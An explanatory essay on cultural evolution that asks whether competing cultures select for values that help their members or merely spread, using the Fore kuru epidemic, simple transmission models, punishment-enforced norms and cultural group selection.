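# Does competition between cultures or agents select for values that are good for their members, or for values that persuade?

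## What does it mean for a value to win, and for whom can it be good?

Values change partly through competition. Peoples conquer, absorb or imitate one another, converts leave one faith for another, and parents succeed or fail in passing their convictions on to their children. Darwin thought that natural selection could act on words as well as on organisms, and since the 1980s the field of cultural evolution has grown up to study how learned behaviour spreads. Values can spread even when they are very bad for the people who hold them, as a disease in the highlands of Papua New Guinea shows.

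Until the 1950s the Fore, a people of the Eastern Highlands, ate their dead relatives. *Cultural factors that affected the spatial and temporal epidemiology of kuru* (Whitfield, Pako and colleagues, 2017), which draws on interviews with elderly people who had taken part or watched as children, describes a religious rite that families performed out of love and respect and to help free the spirit of the dead. Earlier anthropologists had attributed it to taste or a shortage of protein. The rite also transmitted kuru, a fatal brain disease. Women and their children did most of the eating, and over 70% of the more than 2,700 cases that investigators recorded from 1957 onwards were in adult women. *Understanding kuru* (Lindenbaum, 2008) reports that 63 of a sample of 125 men over 21 in one South Fore community had no living wife in 1962.

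Several peoples neighbouring the South Fore decided that kuru was contagious and stopped eating those who died of it. The South Fore blamed it on sorcery and kept eating them. Lindenbaum notes that they already refused to eat anyone who had died of dysentery or leprosy. That rule could have protected them, but it did not cover deaths by sorcery. Some border villages of the Gimi, a neighbouring people, followed the South Fore custom, and kuru killed far more people there than elsewhere among the Gimi. The rite ended under pressure from Australian officials and missionaries, but the disease can lie dormant for fifty years, and the last victim did not die until 2009.

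A practice that expressed love for the dead persisted, and had followers in neighbouring villages, while it was killing the women who kept it up. When cultures, ideas or agents compete, do the winning values tend to be the ones that make their holders' lives better, or the ones that people readily adopt and pass on? The winning values may also be ones that strengthen a group at its members' expense.

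### The basic terms

A **value** is a lasting view of what is good, right or worth pursuing that guides what its holder does. *Understanding values* (Schwartz, 2022) lists six features that all values share. One is that they apply across actions and situations, which separates them from norms about, say, how to behave at a funeral. For the Fore, devotion to the dead was the value, and eating the body was a practice that expressed it. Burial can express the same devotion. When people blame a value for harm, the cause is often a practice, sometimes one that was harmless until circumstances changed.

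Schwartz also holds that people rank their values, and that ten broad ones (such as security, tradition, achievement and benevolence) are probably universal. If that is right, a value usually wins when people who already hold it rank it higher, rather than when new people adopt it.

A **culture** consists of the beliefs, values and practices that people learn from one another rather than inherit genetically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) notes that researchers usually treat culture as information held by individuals, so "Fore culture" is shorthand for what many Fore people have learned. Passing a value from parents to children is **vertical transmission**. Passing it between people who are not parent and child is **horizontal transmission**, although specialists often reserve "horizontal" for transmission between peers and call learning from unrelated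 elders "oblique".

The biologist Richard Dawkins (1976), in *Memes*, a chapter of *The Selfish Gene*, coined the word **meme** for a unit of cultural transmission, such as a tune, a catchphrase or a way of making pots. He proposed that memes, like genes, are replicators. Few researchers in cultural evolution accept this now, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists memetics among the attempts that led to no real research programme. The word is still useful in a looser sense, for any idea, value or practice that people copy from one another, however roughly.

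**Selection** is the process by which some variants become more common because of their own features. A value that becomes common only because an earthquake struck the villages that held rival values has not been selected. *Cultural Evolution* (Chudek, Muthukrishna and Henrich, 2015) gives three requirements for selection: individuals vary, they pass their variants on, and some variants are more likely than others to survive and spread. Copying does not have to be exact. In the paper's example, a young hunter decides how long to make an arrow by averaging the arrows of the three most successful hunters. If those measure 70, 80 and 96 centimetres, the new arrow measures 82, a length that none of the three uses. The learner has still inherited a length from others, and has ignored the arrows of poor hunters. If everyone learns this way and a best length exists, arrows will in many conditions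 converge on it, even if nobody understands aerodynamics.

### What selection acts on, and who gains

Those requirements don't specify what varies and spreads. It can be an idea, which disappears when people drop it for another, without anyone having to die or move. It can also be a group, whose values spread when it outgrows or conquers its neighbours, or when they imitate it. This is called **cultural group selection**, the spread of a cultural trait because groups that have it do better than groups that lack it.

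Selection can also act on individual agents. A company that promotes its most ruthless managers will end up with ruthless executives without changing anyone's mind. A developer that tests several versions of an AI system and releases the one users like best similarly selects for whatever tendencies made users like it.

Knowing what selection acts on does not settle who benefits. Biologists argued for decades over "the" unit of selection, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) attributes much of the confusion to people treating separate questions as one. When fast deer escape predators more often than slow ones, selection acts on individual deer. Whether the deer or the surviving genes benefit in the long run is a separate question. Dawkins likewise wrote that when we explain a cultural trait by its survival value, "we must be clear whose survival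 we are talking about". He thought a cultural trait may have evolved as it did simply because it is advantageous to itself.

The result of a competition therefore needs three separate measures:

- **Spread**: how common a value becomes, by whatever route.
- **Group success**: the group's survival, growth, wealth or power relative to other groups.
- **Member welfare**: how well the lives of the people in the group go for them.

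The Fore rite did well on the first measure, since nearly all Fore women took part. It did badly on the second, because by the early 1960s the South Fore were openly afraid of dying out. Member welfare fell too, and a population average would hide how unevenly. Most of those who died were women, and widowers were left to raise the children and dig the gardens.

None of the three is the same as biological fitness, which is about leaving descendants. The difference matters because much of the literature borrows its vocabulary from parasitology. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, for instance, sorts memes into parasites, which lower the fitness of their hosts, commensals, which leave it unchanged, and mutualists, which raise it. By that test a vow of celibacy looks like a parasite. But a childless life can go very well. In a later essay, *Viruses of the Mind* (1993), Dawkins quotes the philosopher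 Anthony Kenny's memory of the first months as a Catholic priest as "days of fulfilment and tremulous happiness". (Kenny later gave up the priesthood.)

An **attractive value** is one that people are easily persuaded to adopt, whether or not it is good for them. The examples in this table are invented.

| Case | Example | Spread | Group success | Member welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good for members and persuasive | A village prizes long shared suppers. Guests enjoy them and start their own. | High | Little change | Rises |
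| Good but unpersuasive | A sect prizes daily self-examination. It brings calm after ten years and bores newcomers within a week. | Low | Little change | Rises |
| Harmful but persuasive | Students admire anyone who can go without sleep. The admired ones set the fashion, and everyone's health and work suffer. | High | Falls | Falls |
| Good for the group, bad for its members | A city honours boys who join the frontier army at fourteen. It conquers its neighbours, and most of the boys die young. | High, by conquest | Rises | Falls |

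In real cases, a value can spread in more than one way. If the frontier city also has stirring songs, its value spreads by persuasion as well as by conquest.

### How to judge whether a life goes well

Philosophers use "well-being" or "welfare" for what is ultimately good for a person, as opposed to what is useful for getting something else. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) gives wealth as the standard example of the merely useful. This is one reason a rich group, successful by the second measure, may still score poorly on the third.

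Theories of welfare fall into three families. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that its pleasure outweighs its pain. Desire theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as health, friendship or knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. A fourth test, closely related to desire theories, is endorsement on reflection, which means that the person would still stand by this way of living after learning the facts and seeing the alternatives.

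Kuru is bad for its victims on all four theories. A fatal brain disease in the prime of life brings suffering, nobody wants it, it destroys health, and no victim would endorse it on reflection. The theories differ on the boy in the frontier army. His days are cold and frightening, which makes his life worse on a hedonist view. But he has wanted glory since he was six, and he gets it, so his short life is a success on a simple desire theory. On an objective list that includes health and family, he loses a great deal. He would probably endorse his life enthusiastically on reflection, because the city taught him what to admire.

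This last difficulty is general, because another feature on Schwartz's list is that values serve as standards by which people decide what is good or bad and worth doing or avoiding. A value that takes hold therefore changes both a person's life and the standards by which they judge it. Dennett describes how this can happen by small and sensible steps. Someone with a sweet tooth buys a cookbook, which leads to a cookery course. The course is so badly run that the student starts a protest movement, which leads to educational reform and then a law degree. Each new goal grows out of an older one, and the person ends up wanting things they did not want at the start.

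Surveys do not solve this problem. Psychologists who study happiness usually measure it by self-report, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* notes, and people will rate their satisfaction with their lives by the standards they already have. It is not safe to overrule them either. *Viruses of the Mind* warns that the victim of a "mind virus" probably will not know it and may vigorously deny it. But people whose values are good for them would deny it just as vigorously, so the denial is not evidence either way. An outsider who makes the diagnosis also relies on standards learned from other people.

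John Stuart Mill proposed ranking two pleasures by asking people who have experienced both which they prefer. To compare whole ways of life like this, we would ask converts and migrants. They know both sides, but they are an unrepresentative sample, since many of them switched because they had already changed their minds.

People do not always approve of the results of their own values, though. The Fore did not think that kuru was good for them. Lindenbaum describes them spending wealth and effort on finding the sorcerers they blamed, taking the sick on long journeys to healers, and holding public meetings where men denounced the killing of women. They condemned the result by their own values but were wrong about its cause. When people mourn an outcome by their own standards, the judgement that they are doing badly does not depend on an outsider's taste. This is why early death, chronic pain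 and the loss of children are the most useful evidence. The judgement is much less secure when the people who hold the values are content and only the observer is troubled.

### Two inferences that fail

A value can survive for centuries without being good for the people who hold it. Its survival shows only that it has gained new holders as fast as it lost old ones. A value that kills its holders quickly and wins no new ones will vanish, as the Peoples Temple sect did after its leader persuaded more than 900 followers to drink cyanide. Other values may last because they strengthen the group, because they are easy to teach, or because they seem beneficial when they are not. Dennett illustrates the last case with sugar. Sweetness once marked food worth eating, and the same taste now sustains a vast range of recipes, crops and trade routes that has probably done people more harm than good.

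A long record is also weak evidence about rare dangers. Kuru probably began with a chance case of Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, which according to Whitfield and colleagues arises spontaneously in one or two people per million each year. In a population of 7,000, about the size of the South Fore in the early 1960s, that is roughly one case every 70 to 140 years. Generations could have eaten their dead without any sign of trouble, and the available evidence would have supported an elder who defended the rite as tried and tested.

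A value can be persuasive because it is good for the people who hold it, just as a better fishhook is persuasive because it catches more fish. Some people who learn about memes conclude instead that any value that spreads by persuasion must be a kind of infection. Dawkins, who did more than anyone to popularise the comparison, rejected this conclusion in the case of science. Useful computer programs spread because people evaluate them, recommend them and pass them on, while a computer virus spreads only because its code contains the instruction to spread it. The two can nevertheless have similar adoption curves. Dawkins likened science to the useful programs and religious faith to the virus. That division is much cleaner than the evidence in his essay supports, but the distinction between the two ways of spreading is sound.

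The outcome depends on how closely what persuades people matches what helps them. For arrows, the two match closely because a hunter whose arrows are the wrong length loses game within days, and everyone can see who comes home with meat. With kuru, the first symptoms appeared years and sometimes decades after the funeral feast, and the mourners had no way to connect the two.

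## How can a value spread while harming the people who hold it?

Whether a variant spreads depends only on how well it does against its rivals. In *The Evolution of Culture*, the physicist David Deutsch (1994) imagines a species of bird that would be most numerous if every pair nested in April, when food is plentiful. But a gene for nesting in March spreads because early nesters take the best sites. Soon every bird nests in March, in the cold, and there are fewer birds than before. The process stops at March because February nesters would get even better sites but lose too many chicks for their gene to spread.

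Deutsch applies the same reasoning to ideas. A variant becomes common when its holders behave in ways that pass it on more reliably than they would pass on its rivals. Any benefit to the holders matters only to the extent that it helps the variant spread.

Dawkins had made the argument in 1976. He wrote that ideas compete even when they don't contradict each other, because a brain can attend to only one or a few things at a time. His main example was belief in God, whose success he attributed to its psychological appeal. In his account, it answers troubling questions, promises that the next world will put right the injustices of this one, and comforts people as a placebo does. This is a poor example of harm, since comfort is good for the person who feels it, at least on a hedonist view.

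Chain letters are a cleaner case, because recipients spend time and postage on them and get nothing in return. The letters with the most effective threats still reach the most people. In *The Power of the Meme Meme*, Blackmore describes a range of sentences that get people to copy them, from a bare "Copy me!" through versions that add a curse or the promise of three wishes to full chain letters.

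### A model with three numbers

The geneticists Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman put this kind of argument on a mathematical footing in *Cultural Transmission and Evolution* (1981), treating vertical and horizontal transmission separately. The simplest useful model needs only three rates. Suppose that a share p of a population holds some value, that children start out with their parents' value, and that in each period:

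- 100 holders surrounded by non-holders would convert ten of them (b = 0.10);
- three holders in every 100 abandon the value (g = 0.03);
- the holders' numbers grow five percentage points more slowly than everyone else's, because they die younger or raise fewer children (s = 0.05).

Only a fraction 1 − p of the people whom holders approach are non-holders, so conversion adds bp(1 − p) to the share. Abandonment subtracts gp. Slower growth subtracts sp(1 − p), where the factor 1 − p appears because the holders also drag down the average that we compare them with. Together these change the share in each period by

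p[(b − s)(1 − p) − g].

While the value is rare, every 100 holders gain ten converts each period, lose three people who give it up, and fall five behind the population average through early deaths and fewer births. This net gain of two doubles the value's share of the population about every 35 periods. The share settles at 40%, where every 100 holders gain only six converts a period because four in ten of the people they approach already hold the value. Three still give it up, and the holders fall only three behind the population average because their own early deaths and fewer births have lowered it.

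When 40% of the population holds the value, it cuts the whole population's growth by two percentage points per period (40% of the five-point cut in holders' growth). If non-holders grow by 1% per period, the population shrinks by 1% per period while the share who hold the value stays at 40%.

Without conversion and abandonment, the value passes only from parent to child. With b and g at zero, the change in its share is −sp(1 − p), which is negative whenever p is between 0 and 1. A value that 40% of people hold falls to 1% in about 85 periods and then dies out. The harmful value in the first version survives only because its holders keep converting others.

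In *Viruses of the Mind*, Dawkins compares conversion by a charismatic preacher to measles, and inheriting the faith of one's parents to Huntington's disease. Huntington's is fatal, but it persists because symptoms usually begin after people have had their children. Passing values from parent to child similarly filters out those that lead people to have fewer descendants, but not those that make people miserable in old age. A value that pressures people into having more children than they want would even spread by inheritance alone.

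The size of the penalty has a less obvious effect. With b and g as before, the outcomes are:

| Growth penalty for holders (s) | Share at which the value settles | Cut in population growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 67% | 0.7 points |
| 0.03 | 57% | 1.7 points |
| 0.05 | 40% | 2.0 points |
| 0.06 | 25% | 1.5 points |
| 0.07 or more | 0% | none |

Values of middling severity do the most damage in total, because deadlier ones never gain enough holders. Dawkins makes a similar point about computer viruses, noting that one that wrecks every machine immediately will not reach many. If the virus has time to spread first, he adds, there is no limit to the damage it can eventually do. The custom that transmitted kuru also had time to spread before it did its damage.

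The equation has no term for members' welfare. Misery changes the outcome only if it drives people out, puts off converts or reduces the number of descendants. The growth penalty is also a poor proxy for welfare, as the example of celibacy showed. In *Parasites of the mind*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry and the historian Steije Hofhuis therefore object to treating every belief that lowers biological fitness as a parasite. They borrow a joke from the cultural evolutionists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson that parents who want to improve their children's genetic fitness should not help them with their homework, advice that parents would rightly ignore.

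### Copying the admired and the majority

In *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), Boyd and Richerson argue that people can be converted to harmful values because they follow rules of thumb about whom to copy. Evolution could favor these rules because they serve people well on average, though badly in particular cases. According to Chudek and colleagues, for copying to be useful, trial and error must be hard, and the environment must change, but not so fast that the last generation's knowledge is useless. For example, a forager who won't trust what others say about poisonous plants could die testing them.

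One rule people use when learning from others is to copy those who are successful or admired. A boy who watches the best hunter in the village cannot tell which of the man's habits make him good at hunting. He copies the hunter's arrows, and perhaps also his heavy drinking and contempt for farming. Harmful habits can spread widely this way because people copy them along with the useful ones.

Young children follow a version of the rule. In experiments that Chudek and colleagues review, children preferred to learn the names and uses of objects from whoever had shown more skill, even when that person was a stranger and the other was a familiar teacher from their preschool. They still had this preference a week later. They also kept it after seeing the skilled person deliberately deceive someone, which suggests that they were better at judging competence than honesty.

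Another rule is to copy the majority. Suppose a child looks at three adults picked at random and does what most of them do. If 60% of adults hold a value, the child will adopt it with a probability of about 65%. If 40% hold it, the probability drops to about 35%. The rule makes rare values rarer and common ones more common, whether they are good or bad. It would reduce the share of people who hold the value in the model, which never gets past 40%. But children see their neighbours rather than the whole population. If the holders live together in a few villages and form the majority there, the rule will protect the value in those villages.

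### Surviving criticism, or preventing it

Deutsch points out that being copied into the next generation is most of what a gene needs to spread, but only the first step for an idea. The idea must still compete with the other ideas in a person's mind before the person will act on it. People criticise most of their ideas in imagination and discard them without trying them out. An idea that lasts for generations must survive this criticism repeatedly, and Deutsch thinks there are two ways it can do so.

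He calls memes **rational** if they last because people examine them and find them useful, beautiful or right. **Anti-rational memes** last because they disable the holder's ability to examine them, usually through guilt, shame or fear instilled in childhood. His example is parents who no longer believe in their religion but still send their children to religious classes because they would feel too bad about ending the tradition.

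An anti-rational meme does not have to be true, or even about anything real. Deutsch imagines that children who fear a certain hobgoblin grow up to frighten their own children with it. The story will last as long as it fits some widespread weakness in human minds. It probably helps that the hobgoblin doesn't exist, since the storyteller can give it whatever features are most frightening.

In the model, an anti-rational meme has a very low rate of abandonment, g. If g falls from 0.03 to zero and b and s stay the same, the value spreads to everyone instead of settling at 40%, and it cuts population growth by five points instead of two. Several of the "symptoms" of faith that Dawkins lists in *Viruses of the Mind* would lower g, such as the conviction that believing without evidence is a virtue, or hostility to people who leave.

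The distinction is good, but it only partly matches the one between helpful and harmful values. Deutsch accepts that traditional societies pass on useful truths by anti-rational means. A taboo on a poisonous fruit protects people who don't know why they obey it. But they lose the chance to improve on the taboo, or to discover that a small dose of the fruit works as a medicine.

He also makes the much stronger claim that nearly every society before the modern West was "static" and kept itself so by crippling the creativity of its children. He mostly relies on an inference that people have always wanted to suffer less and any improvement would have spread, yet nothing changed, so something must have stopped them from having the ideas. He does not rule out other explanations for slow change, such as small populations, the lack of writing, and the danger of experimenting when a failed harvest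 means starvation.

His optimism about open societies also assumes that people's weaknesses are scattered at random. He says that people everywhere have a taste for some false or harmful ideas, but that they differ in which ones and their tastes change, so only a deep truth can go on pleasing so many different critics. The hobgoblin, however, succeeds because of a weakness that most people share. If most people are also drawn to status, sweetness and the feeling of being in the right, an idea that plays on these can please a very diverse public for a long time without disabling anyone's judgement. Open criticism is a good defence against values that people would reject if they thought about them, but a much weaker one against values they enjoy.

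### Punishment can hold almost any norm in place

A harmful practice can also persist when everyone can criticise it and many do. Imagine a village of 50 households in which each burns 10 units of grain from its harvest every autumn. If a household refuses, the other 49 shun it. The refusing household loses 1 unit for each household that shuns it, or 49 in all. Each of the others loses half a unit by shunning it, because they lose someone to trade with.

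A household that refuses saves 10 and loses 49, so it burns the grain. It might do better to burn its own grain but quietly keep trading with those who refuse. Henrich and Boyd (2001) describe this problem. Punishing wrongdoers benefits everyone, including people who leave the punishing to others, and if enough people do that, the punishment stops. Boyd and Richerson (1992) answer, in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, that people may also punish those who fail to punish. In the village, any household that trades with a shunned household is shunned as well. It saves half a unit and may lose 48, one for each of the other households. Now no household can gain by changing course alone, although each would be 10 units better off if they all stopped burning grain together.

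This calculation depends only on 49 being more than 10, not on whether burning grain does any good. This is why the title includes "or anything else". The same system could enforce a practice that injures everyone who does it as easily as it could enforce digging a well. While everyone complies, the punishment is no burden, because there is nobody to shun.

This explains much more about how a bad norm lasts than about how it begins. A single household that took up shunning in a village where nobody burned grain would lose 24.5 units in trade. Each neighbour would lose only 1 unit from being shunned, far less than the 10 they save by keeping their grain. A household loses more by refusing to burn grain than by burning it only when at least eleven households shun those who refuse. Something else has to bring the practice to that level, such as a ruler's order or a good reason that everyone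 has since forgotten.

People can also obey a norm without holding the value behind it. All 50 households might privately think the bonfire is stupid. But their children see decent people shun anyone who refuses to take part, and some of the children will conclude that refusing is wrong. Punishing people who refuse can therefore produce a value that others sincerely hold.

### How gullible do people have to be?

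Many scholars dislike describing beliefs as infections. Quillette's *Why Mind Viruses Are Real* (2024), which defends the idea, summarises their complaints that this language makes people look like gullible victims of whatever they hear and can lead others to demonise those who hold the beliefs.

The cognitive scientists Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier argue that people are hard to fool, because they check what they hear against what they already believe and consider whether the speaker is competent and means well. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) Mercier argues that most attempts at mass persuasion fail, and that many strange beliefs have little effect on what people do. In 2016, for example, a rumour spread that a pizzeria in Washington was a front for child abuse. One believer turned up with a gun, but most did nothing, or at most left the restaurant a bad review. People who are sure that children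 are in danger nearby would usually do more.

This is a serious objection to the cruder talk of mind viruses, but the argument of this section does not require people to be very gullible. In the model, when 1% of the population holds the harmful value, one non-holder in 1,000 converts in each period. When 40% hold it, four in 100 convert, and the other 96 do not, although they heard the case for the value or could have heard it. A large minority can therefore end up holding a value that is bad for them even if almost everyone resists it almost all the time.

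Choosiness can still stop the value from spreading. While the value is rare, it spreads only if its conversion rate, b, is higher than g + s, which is 0.08 here. If people were slightly harder to convince and b were 0.07, it would never get started. So it matters whether people are choosier about values that would harm them. They surely are when the harm is quick and visible. But if the harm arrives twenty years later, listeners have nothing to check the claim against and can only judge the speaker, who may be capable, kind and sincere.

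Dawkins's strongest evidence for gullibility comes from children, who have to take language and much else on trust. He describes a six-year-old who believes in Father Christmas, tooth fairies and Thomas the Tank Engine. Children drop these beliefs within a few years, but far more of them keep their parents' religion. Childhood credulity cannot explain the difference, because the child was equally credulous about all these beliefs. Adults, however, continue to believe in the religion and to reward the child for believing in it.

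### Are ideas copied at all?

Sperber also objects that people do not really copy ideas. Someone who hears words or watches an action builds an idea from these clues and whatever is already in their head. Dawkins saw the difficulty in 1976 and admitted that he was "on shaky ground" about how faithfully people copy ideas. He wrote that he had learned a lot from the biologist Robert Trivers but had passed none of it on in Trivers's own words.

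Inexact copying matters less for the mathematics than it seems to. Chudek and colleagues point out that about half of the 38 models in Boyd and Richerson's 1985 book deal with traits that vary by degrees, and allow transmission to be more or less accurate. Such traits, like the hunter's averaged arrow, can evolve without exact copies.

However, rebuilding gives values another way to become common. Suppose a preacher teaches a God who does not care about human affairs, and half the congregation goes home believing in a God who watches over them, because that idea is easier to grasp and nicer to think about. The second idea has spread even though nobody who held it converted anyone. The equation above has no term for this. Adding one would favor values that suit the human mind, and people are not drawn only to what is good for them. Deutsch sees a more hopeful side to this, because if people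 have to work out every idea for themselves, each generation has a chance to correct the ideas it receives.

### Is "parasite" only a label?

Defenders of memes are most troubled by the objection that they may be explaining things after the fact. They call an idea that spread a parasite if it did harm and a helpful partner if it did good. The psychologist Steve Stewart-Williams, in *The Case for Memetics*, worries that the central claim, that surviving ideas have features that help them survive, is "almost a definitional truth". A reader of the essay asked what observation could prove the theory wrong.

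In *Parasites of the Mind*, Boudry and Hofhuis (2018) try to make the word "parasite" more precise by saying where it does not apply. Their main challenge comes from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who argued that ideas spread because they serve human purposes, such as amusement or earning other people's gratitude, so there is no need to credit the ideas with purposes of their own. Boudry and Hofhuis agree with her about most of culture. Saying that a cake recipe has manipulated people into passing it on adds nothing to saying that they like the cake. They also reject what they call panmemetics, the view that all of culture is a swarm of selfish ideas using people as hosts.

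They reserve the word "parasite" for certain systems of false belief. They argue that we don't choose beliefs for their usefulness, as we do recipes. We believe something because it strikes us as true, even if we would rather not. Most false beliefs soon run into evidence and disappear. Those that survive tend to be ones that happen to come with protection, such as a reason to distrust anyone who doubts them. Over many retellings, these protections can accumulate without anyone planning them, and the result may look cleverly designed while serving no human purpose. Dennett (2018), in *Comment on Boudry*, compares this to the lancet fluke, a parasite that makes an ant climb a blade of grass. The climb benefits the fluke, not the ant, even though the fluke understands nothing.

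On this account, a harmful value is a parasite only if no person or group benefits from it. Some of the standard examples fail this test. In *Viruses of the Mind*, Dawkins cites television evangelists who ask viewers for money so that they can ask more viewers for money. These appeals resemble a chain letter, but they make the evangelist rich, so ordinary fraud can explain them. To show that a value is a parasite, a historian has to look for hidden beneficiaries and find none, as Hofhuis and Boudry (2019), in *'Viral' Hunts?*, set out to do for the European witch persecutions.

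The theory can be tested, at least in particular cases, because conversions, departures, births and deaths can all be counted without knowing whether a value will win. If one of two competing versions of a belief harms its holders more but also recruits faster and keeps them longer, the model predicts that it will gain on the other. If it loses ground instead, the prediction was wrong. Research of this kind is still rare. Stewart-Williams guesses that what is good for an idea is also good for us about 95% of the time, but nobody has collected the counts needed to turn this guess into an estimate.

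## When does competition between groups favour values that help the group?

Punishment can sustain a harmful norm in one village, such as burning grain, and a useful one in the next, such as digging wells. The villages may live side by side for generations until a drought or a war does far more damage to one than to the other. Darwin wrote in *The Descent of Man* that a high standard of morality gave a person little or no advantage over others in the same tribe, but gave the tribe "an immense advantage" over its rivals.

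The Turkana, who herd livestock in northern Kenya, have no leaders who can order men to fight. Yet their cattle raids on neighbouring peoples involve 315 men on average, most of them not close relatives. Each man would be safer if he hung back, but Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd (2011) found that peers punish men who do this. Turkana raiders also approve of men who raid other peoples and condemn men who raid another Turkana territory, although their own territory would share the spoils in both cases. Such norms may do little for any one raider, but a people without them could hardly assemble a raiding party of 300.

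Richerson, Baldini and colleagues (2016), in *Cultural group selection follows Darwin's classic syllogism for the operation of selection*, apply the usual requirements for selection to groups. Groups must differ, pass their differences on, and succeed or fail partly because of those differences. It is hard for groups to stay different, because people trade, marry and move across almost every border.

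### Why neighbouring groups stay different

Mixing removes most genetic differences between neighbouring groups. A woman who marries into another tribe passes on her genes there whatever she does, but she may not pass on her values, because she has to make herself understood and accepted, and her children will copy the people around them. ASU News' *Is human cooperativity an outcome of competition between cultural groups?* (2020) explains that this is why cultural groups can remain different even if people move between them a lot.

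Cultural differences between groups can persist despite migration. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) point out in *Rapid cultural adaptation can facilitate the evolution of large-scale cooperation* that the border between the Romance and Germanic languages still runs roughly where the Roman advance stopped two thousand years ago, despite massive movement across it. People on the two sides also hold different norms, which lead them to behave differently in economic matters.

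Copying the majority and punishing deviants both help preserve cultural differences between groups. So do accents and dress, which show learners whom to copy. Even preschool children prefer to learn from people who share their accent. Institutions are also harder to copy than tools. A visitor can try a better axe right away, but sees only parts of another group's courts or marriage rules and cannot try them out alone.

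Boyd and colleagues simulate 500 groups of 100 people with two norms, each of which benefits people more where it is already common. Half the groups start with each norm. In every period, each person meets someone else and is more likely to switch norms if that person is doing better. In 2% of these meetings, the other person comes from another group. When people respond only weakly to differences in success, the share of the variation that lies between groups soon drops to about 0.2. When they respond strongly, it stays at about 0.8, because people quickly adopt whichever norm works better in their group. Group size makes little difference to the result for strong responses, so it could apply to peoples of many thousands.

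Geneticists call this share **F_ST**. It is 0 when every group has the same mixture of norms, and 1 when norms differ only between groups.

### How large must the benefit be?

Suppose that a value costs its holders something within their own group. Their numbers grow more slowly than those of the people around them by an amount s, because they take risks for others or because fewer people copy them. The group, however, grows faster the more holders it has. A group in which everyone holds the value grows by b more than one in which nobody does, after subtracting the holders' costs. (In the earlier model, b stood for the rate of conversion.)

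George Price (1970) showed how to split any change in a trait's overall frequency into a part that arises between groups and a part that arises within them. Between groups, those with more holders outgrow the rest. This adds b × V_B, where V_B is the variance of the value's frequency across groups. Within a group where a share p of people hold the value, the holders lose ground at the rate s × p(1 − p), as they did in the model of the harmful value. Over all the groups this subtracts s × V_W, where V_W is the average of p(1 − p). The change in the value's overall frequency, multiplied by the population's average growth factor, is therefore

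bV_B − sV_W.

The value spreads if this is positive, which means that b/s must be greater than V_W/V_B. Since F_ST is V_B as a share of the total, V_B + V_W, we can write the condition as

b/s > (1 − F_ST)/F_ST.

Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, with 800 holders in one and 200 in the other. Each group's frequency is 0.3 from the average of 0.5, so V_B is 0.09. V_W is 0.16, which makes F_ST 0.36, so the benefit must be more than 1.78 times the cost. In this example the cost is 0.05 and the benefit is 0.10, a ratio of 2, and a group with no holders would not grow.

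| | First group | Second group | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holders at the start | 800 of 1,000 (80.0%) | 200 of 1,000 (20.0%) | 1,000 of 2,000 (50.0%) |
| Holders one period later | 856 of 1,080 (79.3%) | 196 of 1,020 (19.2%) | 1,052 of 2,100 (50.1%) |

The value becomes less common within each group but more common overall, because the group where it is common grows by 8% and the other by 2%. If the benefit were 0.08, a ratio of 1.6, the overall share would fall to 49.9%.

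Even with the higher benefit, the gain would not last. As the first group comes to make up most of the population, the difference between the two groups adds less to the value's overall spread, while its holders remain at a disadvantage within their own group. For the value to keep spreading, something has to keep the groups apart or remove the cost of holding it. Punishment can do both. Where everyone shuns a household that refuses to dig the well, refusing leaves the household worse off than digging. The cost s is then zero or negative, and the norm can survive within the group without competition between groups. Competition then only has to affect which of several stable norms spreads to other groups, and a small benefit may be enough for that.

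The benefit b in the condition is the group's growth, and no term measures how well anyone lives. A group can grow by means that its members would never have chosen.

### How different are real groups?

Bell, Richerson and McElreath (2009) compared neighbouring nations' answers to the World Values Survey with genetic data. Even their lower estimate of cultural F_ST was more than ten times the genetic figure. At such low values, the required ratio of group benefit to individual loss is roughly 1/F_ST. If genetic F_ST were 0.005, for example, a gene for self-sacrifice would have to benefit the group 199 times as much as it harmed its bearers, whereas for a value with a cultural F_ST of 0.05 the required ratio would be 19.

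Nineteen is still a high ratio, but estimates vary widely around the averages. Surveys of ethnic groups, religions and nations have produced estimates from just above 0.01 to more than 0.6. At the lower end, a value must help the group 99 times as much as it harms its holders. At the upper end, it can spread even if it helps the group only two thirds as much as it harms them. The range for any particular value therefore has to be measured.

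Some of the measured difference may come from the environment, since herders and farmers could disagree about property without having learned their views from their ancestors. But Bell and his co-authors found large differences among four East African peoples even after allowing for ecology. A harder objection to dismiss is that values may shift gradually with distance, as dialects often do. A researcher who draws a line across the map will then find a difference between the two sides even if the line is not a real boundary between groups. So a calculated F_ST does not show that the people on each side act, win or lose as a group.

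The formula also assumes that each holder brings the same benefit at the same cost, however many others there are. Beheim and Bell (2024), in *Why cultural distance can promote*, work out what happens when this is false. In a stag hunt, where hunters do best if all of them go after the stag but each is tempted to settle for a hare, large differences between groups still help the better norm to spread. When a task needs a division of labour, large differences can hinder the better norm. The whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia, for example, need a harpooner, a bailer, a helmsman, a sailmaker, a carpenter and a blacksmith. If one village honoured only harpooners and another only blacksmiths, F_ST would be very high, but both villages would hunt poorly because each would lack most of the roles it needs.

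### Groups that die out and groups that multiply

A value that helps the group can spread by three routes, which favour different kinds of values. In the oldest and slowest, groups that hold the value survive, grow and found new groups while other groups disappear.

In *Can group-functional behaviors evolve by cultural group selection?*, Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) used records from New Guinea to estimate how often local groups disappeared. A group could disappear without a massacre if its members scattered after a defeat and joined other groups. Soltis et al. concluded that at the rates they estimated, a value that helped groups survive would take 500 to 1,000 years to spread to most groups.

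A simple calculation gives a similar answer. It uses extinction rates that Boyd and colleagues chose for one of their simulations to match those of tribal societies. A group in which nobody follows the helpful norm has a 1.5% chance of disappearing each year, or nearly one in three over 25 years. A group in which everyone follows it never disappears, and people from a surviving group take over the empty land. If one group in 50 follows the norm at the start, about half will after 260 years and nearly all after 520. Halving the extinction rate doubles these times.

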